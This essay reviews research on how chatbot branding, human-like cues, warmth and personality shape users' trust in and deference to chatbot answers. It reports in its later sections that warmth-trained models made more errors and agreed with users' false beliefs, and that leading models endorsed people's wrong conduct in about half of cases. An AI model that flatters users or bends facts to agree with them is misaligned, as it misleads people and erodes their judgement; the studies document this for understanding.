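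People in the same experiment also seemed to lower their expectations after using Theta. Viewers of the companion video who rated the models' cognitive capacities before using it averaged 5.83, while those who rated them afterwards averaged 5.41. For the tool video, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. Eight questions with a faulty assistant apparently lowered the ratings of companion-video viewers to roughly where those of tool-video viewers had started. The evidence for this drop is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the videos, because the researchers found no significant drop when they combined all the groups.

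### What a company's name adds

Theta and the other chatbots in these experiments are invented, so they have no reputation. A direct test of branding would show people the same answer under several names, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and an unknown start-up, and record how often they accept it. None of these experiments did that, and such tests seem to be scarce, so estimates of how much a famous name adds to users' deference rest largely on inference.

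Polls that compare trust in different products cannot show whether branding makes people rely on a chatbot more. People who trust ChatGPT more than a rival may have seen more advertisements for it, but they may also have used it more and found it reliable. A poll cannot separate these causes, and it measures trust, not reliance.

Unlike an invented label, a real name can also carry information. A voter who knew that ChatGPT had made far fewer errors than Claude in the test before the US midterms would be right to give the ChatGPT name more weight on voting questions. But most people don't base their impression of a brand on such tests, and a product that writes excellent emails can still be unreliable on registration deadlines. An impression of one product can also spread to others that share its name, as the National Advertising Division feared with Microsoft's several versions of Copilot.

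### The health department and the friend

The evidence on the name of a public body is better. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) studied 61 Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) in rural Rajasthan, India. ASHAs are female health workers who support mothers and newborns in their own communities. Those in the study had an average of about 15 years' experience, and none had used a chatbot built on a language model.

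The researchers mocked up four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same advice in different voices. The first, a neutral bot with a picture of a robot, said the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis should be given at birth. The second cited the share of local ASHAs who give it at birth. The third, ASHA-Friend-Bot, attributed the advice to "Radhika, an ASHA in your area". The fourth, Health-Dept-Bot, carried the health department's emblem and cited its guidelines.

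When the workers compared the bots in pairs, the friend bot won 53 of its 61 comparisons and the health department bot won only 11. Workers said the friend bot felt like another ASHA, whom they could ask about menstruation or family planning without fear of judgement. One worker said she had stopped asking about her mistakes after a supervisor scolded her over a typing error in front of 15 colleagues. Many workers found the health department bot strict and long-winded.

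Each worker then read four exchanges, two on routine matters and two on situations where official advice was hard to carry out, and said whether she would follow the bot's advice. Half the answers were wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues report percentages separately for the routine and the difficult questions. Converting these back into counts and adding them together gives the following:

| Voice of the chatbot | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
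|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| What most local ASHAs do | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The workers followed the department's correct advice as readily as anyone else's but rejected nearly all of its wrong advice. They accepted almost everything from the friend. This is the opposite of what we would expect if authority simply made people defer. The numbers are small, but a gap between 2 in 25 and 34 in 36 is far too wide to be explained by chance.

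Wadhwa and colleagues think the official tone made workers pause. One worker said she already knew the right answer, "but when it came in that official style I slowed down and compared." The friendly voice had the opposite effect on another, who recalled "just a quick yes".

The four voices changed what the wrong answers claimed as well as how they sounded, which may be a simpler explanation. One question asked what to do when a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects. The department's wrong answer was that its guidelines tell ASHAs not to insist. A worker who had trained on those guidelines could recognise this as false. The friend's wrong answer was that an ASHA at the same health centre had stopped counselling the family. That could easily be true, and no one could check it from memory.

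If this is right, the result depends on what users already know. A new mother who has never seen the guidelines can't check the official answer against them, so the emblem may well lead her to defer to it. The study cannot settle this, because every participant was a trained health worker. One recent recruit, who did not yet know her colleagues, said it was easier to go by the department's guidelines.

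ASHAs also have good reason to believe a colleague, because experienced ASHAs know which advice families will accept and are held accountable if they mislead someone. The chatbot gained some of that trust by speaking as a colleague, but no real colleague was accountable for its story. On this evidence, a designer who chose a health chatbot's voice by asking users which one they liked best would pick the one that led them to make the most errors.

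The workers in the study saw only still images of single exchanges, and saying they would follow the advice is easier than following it with a real family. Longer use might weaken or strengthen the effect of either voice. The researchers suggest combining the two by presenting a colleague's story and then the official guideline. This might keep the comfort of the friendly voice while giving trained workers something to check, but the researchers didn't test it.

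### A scientific voice

An expert manner may increase trust much less when no institution backs the chatbot. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight versions of a chatbot that differed in attitude, authority and reasoning style. Neither authority nor reasoning style affected how much people said they trusted it, although the overall difference among the eight versions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

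Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, studied what people did as well as what they felt. At Delft University of Technology, they wrote two versions of a conversation about coffee and heart health. The friendly version used emojis and jokes, and recommended filtered coffee partly because "it's tastier too!" The scientific version called filtered coffee "less atherogenic", meaning less likely to clog the arteries. The writing style was enough to suggest an expert title. In an earlier check, people picked "health expert" as the best description of the scientific version in 28 of 42 cases, compared with 11 of 44 for the friendly version.

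In the main experiment, 57 people from the EU and the UK each worked through one version with three questions and answers. One answer contained a factual error. Every answer came with two links to accurate sources, so participants could have caught the mistake by opening them. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The researchers expected the scientific voice to discourage checking and lead to more errors.

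The scientific voice made no measurable difference. The two groups agreed with the chatbot about equally often, were about equally accurate, and gave it similar ratings for competence, benevolence and risk. With so few people and only three questions each, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, so it does not show that a scientific voice is harmless.

Degachi and colleagues found that people returned to the source pages more often with the friendly version, though they did not open significantly more of the links. I would put little weight on the first result. Four people viewed source pages more than 20 times each, while most viewed none. The researchers used a Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of such counts is about equal to their average, but here it was roughly 16 times the average. They also fitted 18 coefficients to data from only 57 people. Under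 these conditions, chance can easily produce a result that looks significant.

The same caution applies to the study's suggestion that the right voice depends on the user. People with low health literacy, meaning difficulty finding and using health information, checked sources more often with the scientific version, but there were only 17 people in this group. People with high health literacy checked sources less often with that version. Perhaps the jargon led the first group to look for an explanation and reassured the second that an expert was talking.

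The clearest finding is that two-thirds of the participants, 38 of the 57, opened no source, although every answer offered two. The mere presence of links reassured some of them. One participant was satisfied with the chatbot because it had "pasted source links", and added, "I did not double check it."

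## How human-like features change trust in what a chatbot says

The two coffee chatbots differed only in how they wrote. Companies have many other ways to make a chatbot resemble a person. They can give it a name, a face or a voice, or have it pause as if typing, make small talk, call itself "I" or claim to have feelings. Features like these are human-like cues, and researchers call people's tendency to see human qualities in a machine "anthropomorphism".

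A human-like cue could lead people to trust a chatbot's answer in two ways. On the social-partner account, people respond to the chatbot with habits they learned from dealing with other people, even though they know it is a machine. They may take its word because it seems to mean well or because doubting it feels rude. On the capable-mind account, the cue makes people think the chatbot understands, remembers and reasons, and they trust its answers because a system with those abilities should usually be right.

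If the social-partner account is correct, even a cue unrelated to ability, such as a first name, should raise trust. If the capable-mind account is correct, a cue should raise trust only when it makes the system seem more able, so a chatbot's claim to feel lonely may not raise trust at all.

### From ELIZA to the media equation

The social-partner account grew out of reactions to very simple programs. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, largely by rephrasing what people typed as questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

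In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University studied such reactions systematically. In one experiment, Nass and his colleagues found that people rated a computer's performance more favourably when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. People similarly soften criticism when they give it face to face. In their book *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass argued that people treat computers and other media much as they treat real people.

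*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) applies this idea to current systems, arguing that human-like language and displays of empathy trigger social responses that "bypass critical evaluation". The early work does not establish that much, because people can be polite to a machine, or confide in it, without believing what it tells them about the world. In the 2023 mental-health experiment, ELIZA's users rated its trustworthiness at only about 2 out of 7.

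### Voices, faces and signs of typing

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested the effects of a voice and the word "I" on 2,165 American adults. Each participant asked what looked like a language model 20 ready-made questions about health, medicines, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone read the same answers, except that each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some participants also heard a synthetic female voice read the answers aloud.

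People who heard the voice found the system more human-like and rated its answers as more accurate. But they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were just as likely to say they would check its answers against other sources.

The word "I" had no overall effect. It made answers about medicines seem more accurate and less risky, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. The researchers speculate that "I" may suggest an expert on medicine but just an opinion on careers. They also suggest that people may have ignored the opening phrase because it was the same every time, whereas the voice lasted for the whole answer.

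A voice may also affect what people do. Communications of the ACM reported that University of Luxembourg researchers had tested synthetic voices and concluded that the voices directly influence users' choices. Enjoyment may be one reason. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports University of Kansas research in which a human-like voice made voice assistants more enjoyable, and greater enjoyment went with lower perceived security risk and less intention to stop using them. The link between enjoyment and perceived risk could run the other way, since people who worry less about security may enjoy the assistant more. Worry about security is also different from doubt about an answer, so this result bears only indirectly on deference.

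Faces can raise trust as well. Baake, Schmitt and Metag, in *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, showed AI-generated avatars explaining science to 491 people, who found the more realistic ones more trustworthy. This goes against the "uncanny valley", the idea that an almost human face makes people uneasy. But realistic avatars also look better made, so people may have been responding to quality as much as to human likeness.

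The evidence for text cues is weaker. In *Tricking into Trusting?*, Krämer, Lamia and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT two social cues, typing behaviour and a personal form of address. They measured 617 participants' trust in its ability, integrity and benevolence, meaning its goodwill towards the user. Typing behaviour raised trust in benevolence but not in ability or integrity. This fits the social-partner account, because a typing display has no bearing on a system's ability. It also suggests a limit to that account, since users can see a chatbot as well-meaning without trusting its ability more.

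Heppner et al. (2024), in *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages*, found that sociable wording made chatbots seem warmer and more human-like to 168 people but did not change how competent the chatbots seemed or how much people trusted them. Krämer, Kühn and Horstmann (2025), in *My AI is not My (Virtual) Friend*, also found human-like design cues that did not foster trust.

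Claims of closeness may even lower trust. *CompanionSim* (2026), which used synthetic conversations to study human-like chatbot behaviour, found that Americans trusted a chatbot less, liked it less and found it less human when it made claims about its relationship with the user. Trust also fell when a chatbot described itself as reasoning, which doesn't fit the capable-mind account well. Perhaps people accept an ability when they see a chatbot use it but become suspicious when the chatbot advertises it. Reminders that the chatbot was an AI also lowered trust in its competence.

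### Intelligence and feelings

Colombatto and colleagues tested the capable-mind account more directly by asking what kind of mind people saw in ChatGPT. Psychologists distinguish intelligence (capacities such as reasoning, planning and memory) from experience (feelings such as pleasure, fear and guilt). In July and August 2024, American adults rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities of each kind, and separately on consciousness. The 410 people in the analysis rated its intelligence at 59 on average and its experience at 12. On consciousness, 43% gave it the lowest possible score.

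The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The advice really came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control how accurate it was. Participants disagreed with the advice on 38.57% of questions. They switched on 58.3% of those, about twice the rate at which readers of hotel reviews had switched to their classifier's verdict.

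Switching answers barely changed participants' accuracy, because the advice was no more accurate than their own first answers. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for participants' first answers and 63.1% for their final answers. Participants switched about as often in the last 20 questions as in the first 20, and those who happened to get better advice were no more likely to follow it.

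The more intelligent people thought ChatGPT was, the more often they switched, by about three percentage points for every ten extra points of attributed intelligence. People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT switched slightly less often. This second association was barely significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.042), although a Bayesian analysis supported it more strongly.

People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more general trust in its advice (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not switch more often. The correlation with switching was −0.10, too weak to establish a negative link, though the Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. People who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT, yet they took its advice on geography questions less often than other participants did.

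All these findings are correlations. Colombatto and colleagues did not vary how intelligent participants thought ChatGPT was, so they could not test whether that belief causes people to switch. Getting many good answers from ChatGPT could lead someone both to think it intelligent and to follow its advice. The researchers also excluded 82 people who could not reliably recall what ChatGPT had just chosen. This was a reasonable attention check, but it removed the people who took least notice of the advice, so the 58.3% may be too high for users in general.

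Chen and colleagues' experiment with the companion video comes closer to a causal test. The video hardly changed agreement with Theta's answers, but this does not refute the capable-mind account. The video raised ratings of cognitive capacities by only about half a point, or 8% of the scale. On Colombatto's figures, a rise of that size would go with only two or three percentage points more switching, which is too small a change for Chen's experiment to have detected. The video also raised ratings of emotional capacities, which might have reduced reliance.

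People can also trust a chatbot's ability without finding it human-like. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 exchanges between 115 people and chatbots that varied in competence, warmth and empathy. Competence predicted how much people trusted a chatbot, but not how human-like they found it. Participants felt more connected to the chatbots when discussing personal subjects, such as relationships, than factual ones. Colombatto and colleagues likewise caution that a capacity for emotion may matter more when people seek advice on relationships or mental health than when they compare populations.

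### Human-like chatbots in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-stage study of 3,500 people. During the project, all four researchers worked at Google, which sells its own chatbots.

In the first stage, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as at least somewhat human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious. But fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not. They wrote about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how quickly it replied (23%). These percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the answers into categories on which human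 coders often disagreed. Still, the gap is so wide that the 75% is probably due in large part to the question itself, since people may tick "conscious" on a form without having thought about it during the chat.

People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot as more human-like (3.98 on a five-point scale) than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (3.29).

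The second stage was a randomised experiment with 400 people in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The most human-like version of the chatbot had a local first name, such as Alex, and a human emoji. It varied the speed and length of its replies, wrote informally, showed warmth and empathy, and asked friendly follow-up questions. The plainest version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts in a neutral tone. Of the other two versions, one had only the human-like presentation and the other had only the sociable manner. Participants always knew they were talking to an AI.

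The researchers measured trust with a game played for real money. Each participant received 100 points and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the chatbot then decided how much to return. If a participant sent 60 points, the chatbot received 180. The participant would finish with 130 points if the chatbot returned 90, and with 40 if it returned nothing. Participants were told that the chatbot's goal was to get as many points as possible, so sending points made sense only for someone who expected it to share.

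People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher than the plainest on a five-point scale of human-likeness, but they entrusted almost the same amount to both. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than 0.2 standard deviations. The human-like version also didn't seem more competent, intelligent or conscious. The capable-mind account can explain this, since the design made the chatbot seem more human but no more able. The result is harder to explain with the social-partner account, because people should have entrusted more to a friendlier partner.

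Two limitations of the experiment, however, weaken the case against human-like design. The game measures whether people expect a chatbot to be generous, not whether they believe what it tells them about medicines or elections. According to the paper's abstract, human-like design increased anthropomorphism in all the countries, but the most human-like version did so significantly only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. The design may not have worked as intended in Egypt, India and Japan, so the results from those countries cannot show how finding a chatbot more human affects trust.

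In Brazil, the human-like design increased people's reported trust in the chatbot, their willingness to use it again and their sense that it could be a friend. In Japan, the version with human-like presentation but no added warmth lowered all three. The researchers suggest that Japanese users, who are more familiar with human-like machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

These national differences are less certain than the overall result. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers call the comparisons exploratory. They compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 estimates. About five of those would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere. The evidence is too weak to conclude that human-like design raises trust in Brazil and lowers it in Japan.

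The effect on engagement was clearer. People sent 0.25 standard deviations more messages to the most human-like version than to the plainest, and in the first stage 76% had said they would like a more human-like AI in future. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to add human-like cues even if those cues don't increase trust. Longer conversations can also increase total deference, because a user who asks more questions but accepts the same share of answers without checking accepts more wrong ones.

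### A financial adviser called David

People may respond differently when they could lose money than when the subject is as safe as food. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a simulated chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot was named "David" or "bot#156", had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, and wrote in either a friendly, conversational style or a detached, procedural one. Each participant saw one of the eight possible combinations.

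Conversational writing combined with human-like pauses made the adviser seem more human, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photo raised the rating by 0.20 points, a borderline result, and the name made no difference. Together, the eight designs explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human the adviser seemed. They had no significant effect on trust in the adviser's competence or goodwill.

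Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that anthropomorphism lowers perceived risk by increasing trust. They base this on how participants perceived the adviser, not on which design they saw. People who found the adviser more human also trusted it more, and those who trusted its competence more saw less risk in following its recommendation. But participants rated human-likeness, trust and risk together at the end, so someone who liked the conversation may have given favourable ratings on all three. The experiment does not show that a company could lower perceived risk by making its adviser more human-like.

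Overall, people who found the adviser more human saw slightly more risk in its recommendation, with a correlation of 0.10. According to the paper's abstract, both kinds of trust lowered perceived risk, but in the results only trust in the adviser's competence was associated with lower perceived risk. Trust in its goodwill was associated with slightly higher perceived risk or had no clear link to it, depending on the analysis.

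Financial knowledge helps explain the mixed results. Overall, people who rated their own knowledge as low saw slightly less risk when they found the adviser more human, while those who rated it as high saw more. In the low-knowledge group, each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with a 0.09-point fall in perceived risk through trust in the adviser's competence, with no clear direct link to offset it. In the high-knowledge group, the fall through trust was only 0.06 points, and human-likeness was also directly linked to a 0.16-point rise in perceived risk.

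This pattern is worrying because novices are the least able to recognise a bad recommendation. The differences are tiny, though, at about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the fullest model explained only about 7% of the variation in perceived risk. Seeing less risk is a mistake only if the investment is riskier than the person thinks. Reani and colleagues measured how risky the recommendation seemed, not whether people would have followed it.

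### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers use the word "trust". *Trust in AI chatbots* (Ng and Zhang, 2025) reviewed 40 articles and found that researchers defined and measured it inconsistently. People can believe a statement without thinking well of the system that made it, as the listeners in *Believing Anthropomorphism* did, or credit ChatGPT with good intentions without thinking it any more capable. Studies of benevolence and studies of perceived accuracy can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same cue and both be right. Whether people believe the statement is more relevant to deference than whether they think well of the system.

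Questionnaires also tend to find larger effects than behavioural tests do. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier research in which human-likeness affected reported trust more than behaviour, which depended more on whether the advice was accurate. In some experiments, human-like design reduced an AI's influence. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* describes a series of studies in which people became less likely to cooperate with a human-like agent over time, while cooperation with a robotic agent stayed steady. In a self-driving car simulation, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent. Single short sessions, such as the four-minute chats with GPT-4o, would not reveal a gradual change.

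The effect of higher stakes is harder to judge. Neither the financial experiment nor the six-country experiment found that human-like design raised average trust, but they differed in subject, design and measure of trust as well as in what people stood to lose. To isolate the effect of stakes, a study would need to use the same cues and the same measure of trust for both a harmless question and a serious one. The effect of culture is also hard to isolate, because a cue that seems human in one country may not in another. A difference in trust between countries may therefore reflect how people understood the cue rather than how readily they trust a machine they see as human.

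Researchers also use "human-like design" to cover very different features, from a voice that accompanies every word of an answer to a name at the top of the screen that is easy to forget. The six-country experiment combined a name, an emoji, informal wording and changes of pace in a single treatment, so its results cannot show which of them mattered. The financial experiment tested its cues separately, and the name had no effect. If that holds for other chatbots, renaming "David" as "bot#156" would remove the most obvious human-like cue but keep the most effective one, the conversational style.

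## How warmth and the role of helper affect reliance

Commercial chatbots are usually warm as well as informal, with a friendly greeting, praise for the question and an offer of further help. This warmth could affect reliance by making users more willing to accept the same answer or, if a company trains a model to be warm, by changing the answer itself.

### What an offer of help conveys

People judge an adviser's ability, goodwill and honesty separately, at least in principle. A neighbour who offers to fix your boiler may mean well and admit that he has never opened one, so you can think him kind and honest and still call a plumber. A chatbot that opens with "I'm here to help" also suggests goodwill without showing ability, but the line is weaker evidence than the neighbour's offer because it appears whatever the user is about to ask.

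The line would do little harm if people always judged a chatbot's goodwill and ability separately, but sometimes they don't. Krämer and colleagues' typing display raised perceived goodwill without changing perceived ability. In the 2023 mental-health experiment, however, people who read that a chatbot had caring motives also rated its advice as more effective. The role of helper may even suggest ability directly, since people who walk up to a help desk assume that the staff can answer their question.

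Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa were "assistants" well before ChatGPT. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic gave the role an influential definition for language models in 2021, when *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. By that standard, a chatbot that pleases users by misleading them is a bad assistant. But these aims can still conflict in training. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of the approach, describes sycophancy as partly a product of helpfulness "taken to the extreme", since a model that assumes the user is right will seem more helpful.

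More recently, companies have also aimed for friendliness. OpenAI has said that it trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic has said that it wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*).

### A warm chatbot with a web search one click away

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether warmth makes people more likely to accept the same answer. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions with four options each, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror (bottlenose dolphins). Each question came with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and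 ended by offering to explore the topic further. The neutral version gave the same content plainly. Participants could question the chatbot, open a web search with one click or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Warmth made no measurable difference to whether people checked the answers. Checking looked more like a personal habit than a response to the answer, because 82 people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none.

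Warmth made people agree more with wrong answers. In the researchers' statistical model, an average participant accepts a wrong answer about 35% of the time from the neutral chatbot and 53% from the warm one. The 53% figure is very uncertain, and anything from about 37% to 68% would fit the data.

Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth's effect was significant only for wrong answers (p = 0.030). They suggest that a warm tone sways people when their sources conflict. But the estimate for right answers was almost as large (0.66 against 0.72 in the statistical model's units) and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). It implies a rise in agreement from about 75% to 85%. The simpler reading is that warmth raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike, though this is tentative because the effect also missed significance when the researchers pooled all the answers (p = 0.077).

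The extra agreement did not measurably lower accuracy, even on the questions the chatbot got wrong. With four options, someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer can still choose another wrong one, so some of the people who agreed because the chatbot was warm would have been wrong anyway.

The researchers did not test whether warmth sways some people more than others. They found that people who trusted chatbots, or who felt familiar with a topic, accepted wrong answers more readily regardless of the chatbot's tone. Trusting participants also opened other sources less often. The researchers treat this trust as an attitude people held before the study, but participants reported it after the task. By then, those who checked other sources had probably found some of the chatbot's mistakes, so low trust may have been as much a result of checking as a cause of it.

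People who knew more about AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they checked no more often. Perhaps they were better at judging what they found. People who consulted other AI tools more were also more accurate overall, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted them more than usual. The higher accuracy may therefore have come from the kind of person who consults other tools, which casts doubt on the researchers' recommendation to use a second one.

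Hardly any participants seemed to notice the chatbot's tone. Only seven mentioned it when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of those held it against the chatbot. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

### Warmth and tailored answers

In *Personalized to Persuade*, the same three researchers (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found something different when the advice had no right answer. They asked 407 people in the UK to decide on a budget for Harborview, a fictional city with a planned flood barrier. Participants read an expert assessment that recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, decided whether to approve it, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then an assistant built on GPT-5.4 argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants decided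 again.

Every assistant used the same counterarguments. Half were warm, with a few emojis and a greeting that praised the question. Half tailored their explanations to the participant's work, studies or hobbies, so a nurse might read an analogy about a hospital ward. The two features varied independently, so we can separate their effects.

The plain assistant, which was neither warm nor tailored to the user, lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone weakened this effect by about 7 points. An assistant with both was about 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that references to a user's background may suit a friendly assistant but seem out of place in a neutral one.

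I would not conclude much from this pattern. The effects were smaller than the study could reliably detect, and studies tend to overestimate the effects they find under those conditions. Warmth and tailoring also made the answers easier to read, and tailoring made them longer. After the researchers controlled for length and readability, neither warmth nor tailoring had a significant effect on its own, although the two together still had a different effect from each separately.

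Neither feature detectably changed what people decided. Of those who first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the chat, depending on the assistant. Yazan and colleagues take this to suggest that users are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The design can't show that, because the assistant always spoke last and the experts never replied. A human critic with the same arguments might have persuaded just as many people.

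The two experiments provide little evidence that a warm tone has a large or consistent effect on reliance. They may understate the effect, though, because participants rated the warmth of the "neutral" chatbots above the midpoint, at 4.78 out of 7 in the first experiment and 4.49 in the second. The researchers were therefore comparing a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the greeting or the offer of help, because both came with praise and emojis. A direct test of "How can I help?" would have to change only that line.

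### How much personality

Warmth is one part of a chatbot's personality, and a stronger personality does not always increase users' trust. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) gave 150 American adults ten minutes to plan a day trip to New York with a chatbot. The researchers set the chatbot's personality to low, medium or high on all of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use to describe people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability.

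Trust averaged 5.30 for the low version, 5.79 for the medium and 5.52 for the high. According to the abstract, the medium version scored significantly higher than the other two on all six measures, including trust. The detailed results show a significant difference from the low version on all six, but from the high version only on intelligence and likeability. The gap in trust between the medium and high versions could therefore be due to chance.

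The low version is also an odd baseline, because a chatbot that scores low on every trait is disorganised, uncooperative and anxious as well as reserved, and people have good reason to distrust it. The experiment therefore does not show that adding personality to a competent, neutral chatbot would raise trust.

The study measured attitudes, not whether people followed bad suggestions. It does offer a hint that people can trust an assistant more without getting more done with it. Of the 50 people in each group, 41 finished all seven planning steps with the medium version, which was the most trusted, compared with 44 with the low version and 45 with the high. These differences are too small to mean much.

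### When training for warmth changes the answers

The warm and neutral chatbots in *The Decision to Verify* started from identical content, because the researchers had one rewrite the other's answers. A company that trains a model to be warm can't be sure that the content of its answers will stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite about 3,700 replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then further trained five language models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies.

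The researchers then asked the original and the warm models questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more errors on all four. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, from starting rates of 4% to 35%. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but the highest average in the paper's results is 12.1 points.

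The gap depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief, such as that London is the capital of France | 11.0 |
| A false belief together with an emotion | 12.1 |

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Warmth therefore probably caused the warm models' additional errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

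Nearly all the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a company that checked only those tests would have missed the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as whatever leads users to infer good intentions. They suggest that people who write warmly often avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns to write warmly may also learn to avoid contradicting users. If they are right, a company that trains a model to show more goodwill can end up with one whose ability users should trust less.

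All five models date from 2024, and companies may use more careful methods than the researchers did. A model could learn from examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a good therapist's replies. The result shows that the researchers' kind of training can make a model less accurate, but it doesn't show that every friendly chatbot has lost accuracy.

A small increase in errors matters more if users also become more likely to accept them. Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and a user accepts 35% of the wrong ones, or 7 errors. If warmth raises the number of wrong answers to 27, the user accepts between 9 and 10. If warmth also raises the acceptance rate to 53%, the user accepts about 14, twice as many as with the neutral chatbot. The error increase and the acceptance rates come from different experiments with different questions, so this calculation is only an illustration.

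### Flattery that passes for honesty

Warm models agreed more often with users' false beliefs, and agreement seems to raise trust far more than a friendly tone does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy about people's own conduct. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

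The researchers then had 800 Americans discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Participants also put more trust in the chatbot that agreed with them. The researchers measured trust in its capability and trust in its integrity separately, and each was more than 0.4 points higher. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Telling people what they want to hear can therefore make a chatbot seem both more capable and more honest, so people may not judge its honesty separately and mark it down for flattery.

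Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read supposedly neutral replies as support. Some of the gap may therefore come from participants marking down a chatbot that criticised them, rather than trusting a flattering one more.

To separate the effects of agreement and tone, one experiment asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a dilemma and read a chatbot's reply. The reply either took their side or did not, and its style was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Agreement increased people's trust in the chatbot's integrity, and a warm tone appeared to reduce that increase, though this effect was barely significant. The researchers conclude that making a sycophantic chatbot sound less friendly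 is unlikely to help.

In another experiment, researchers told 801 people that the same replies came from either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement influenced their judgement just as much.

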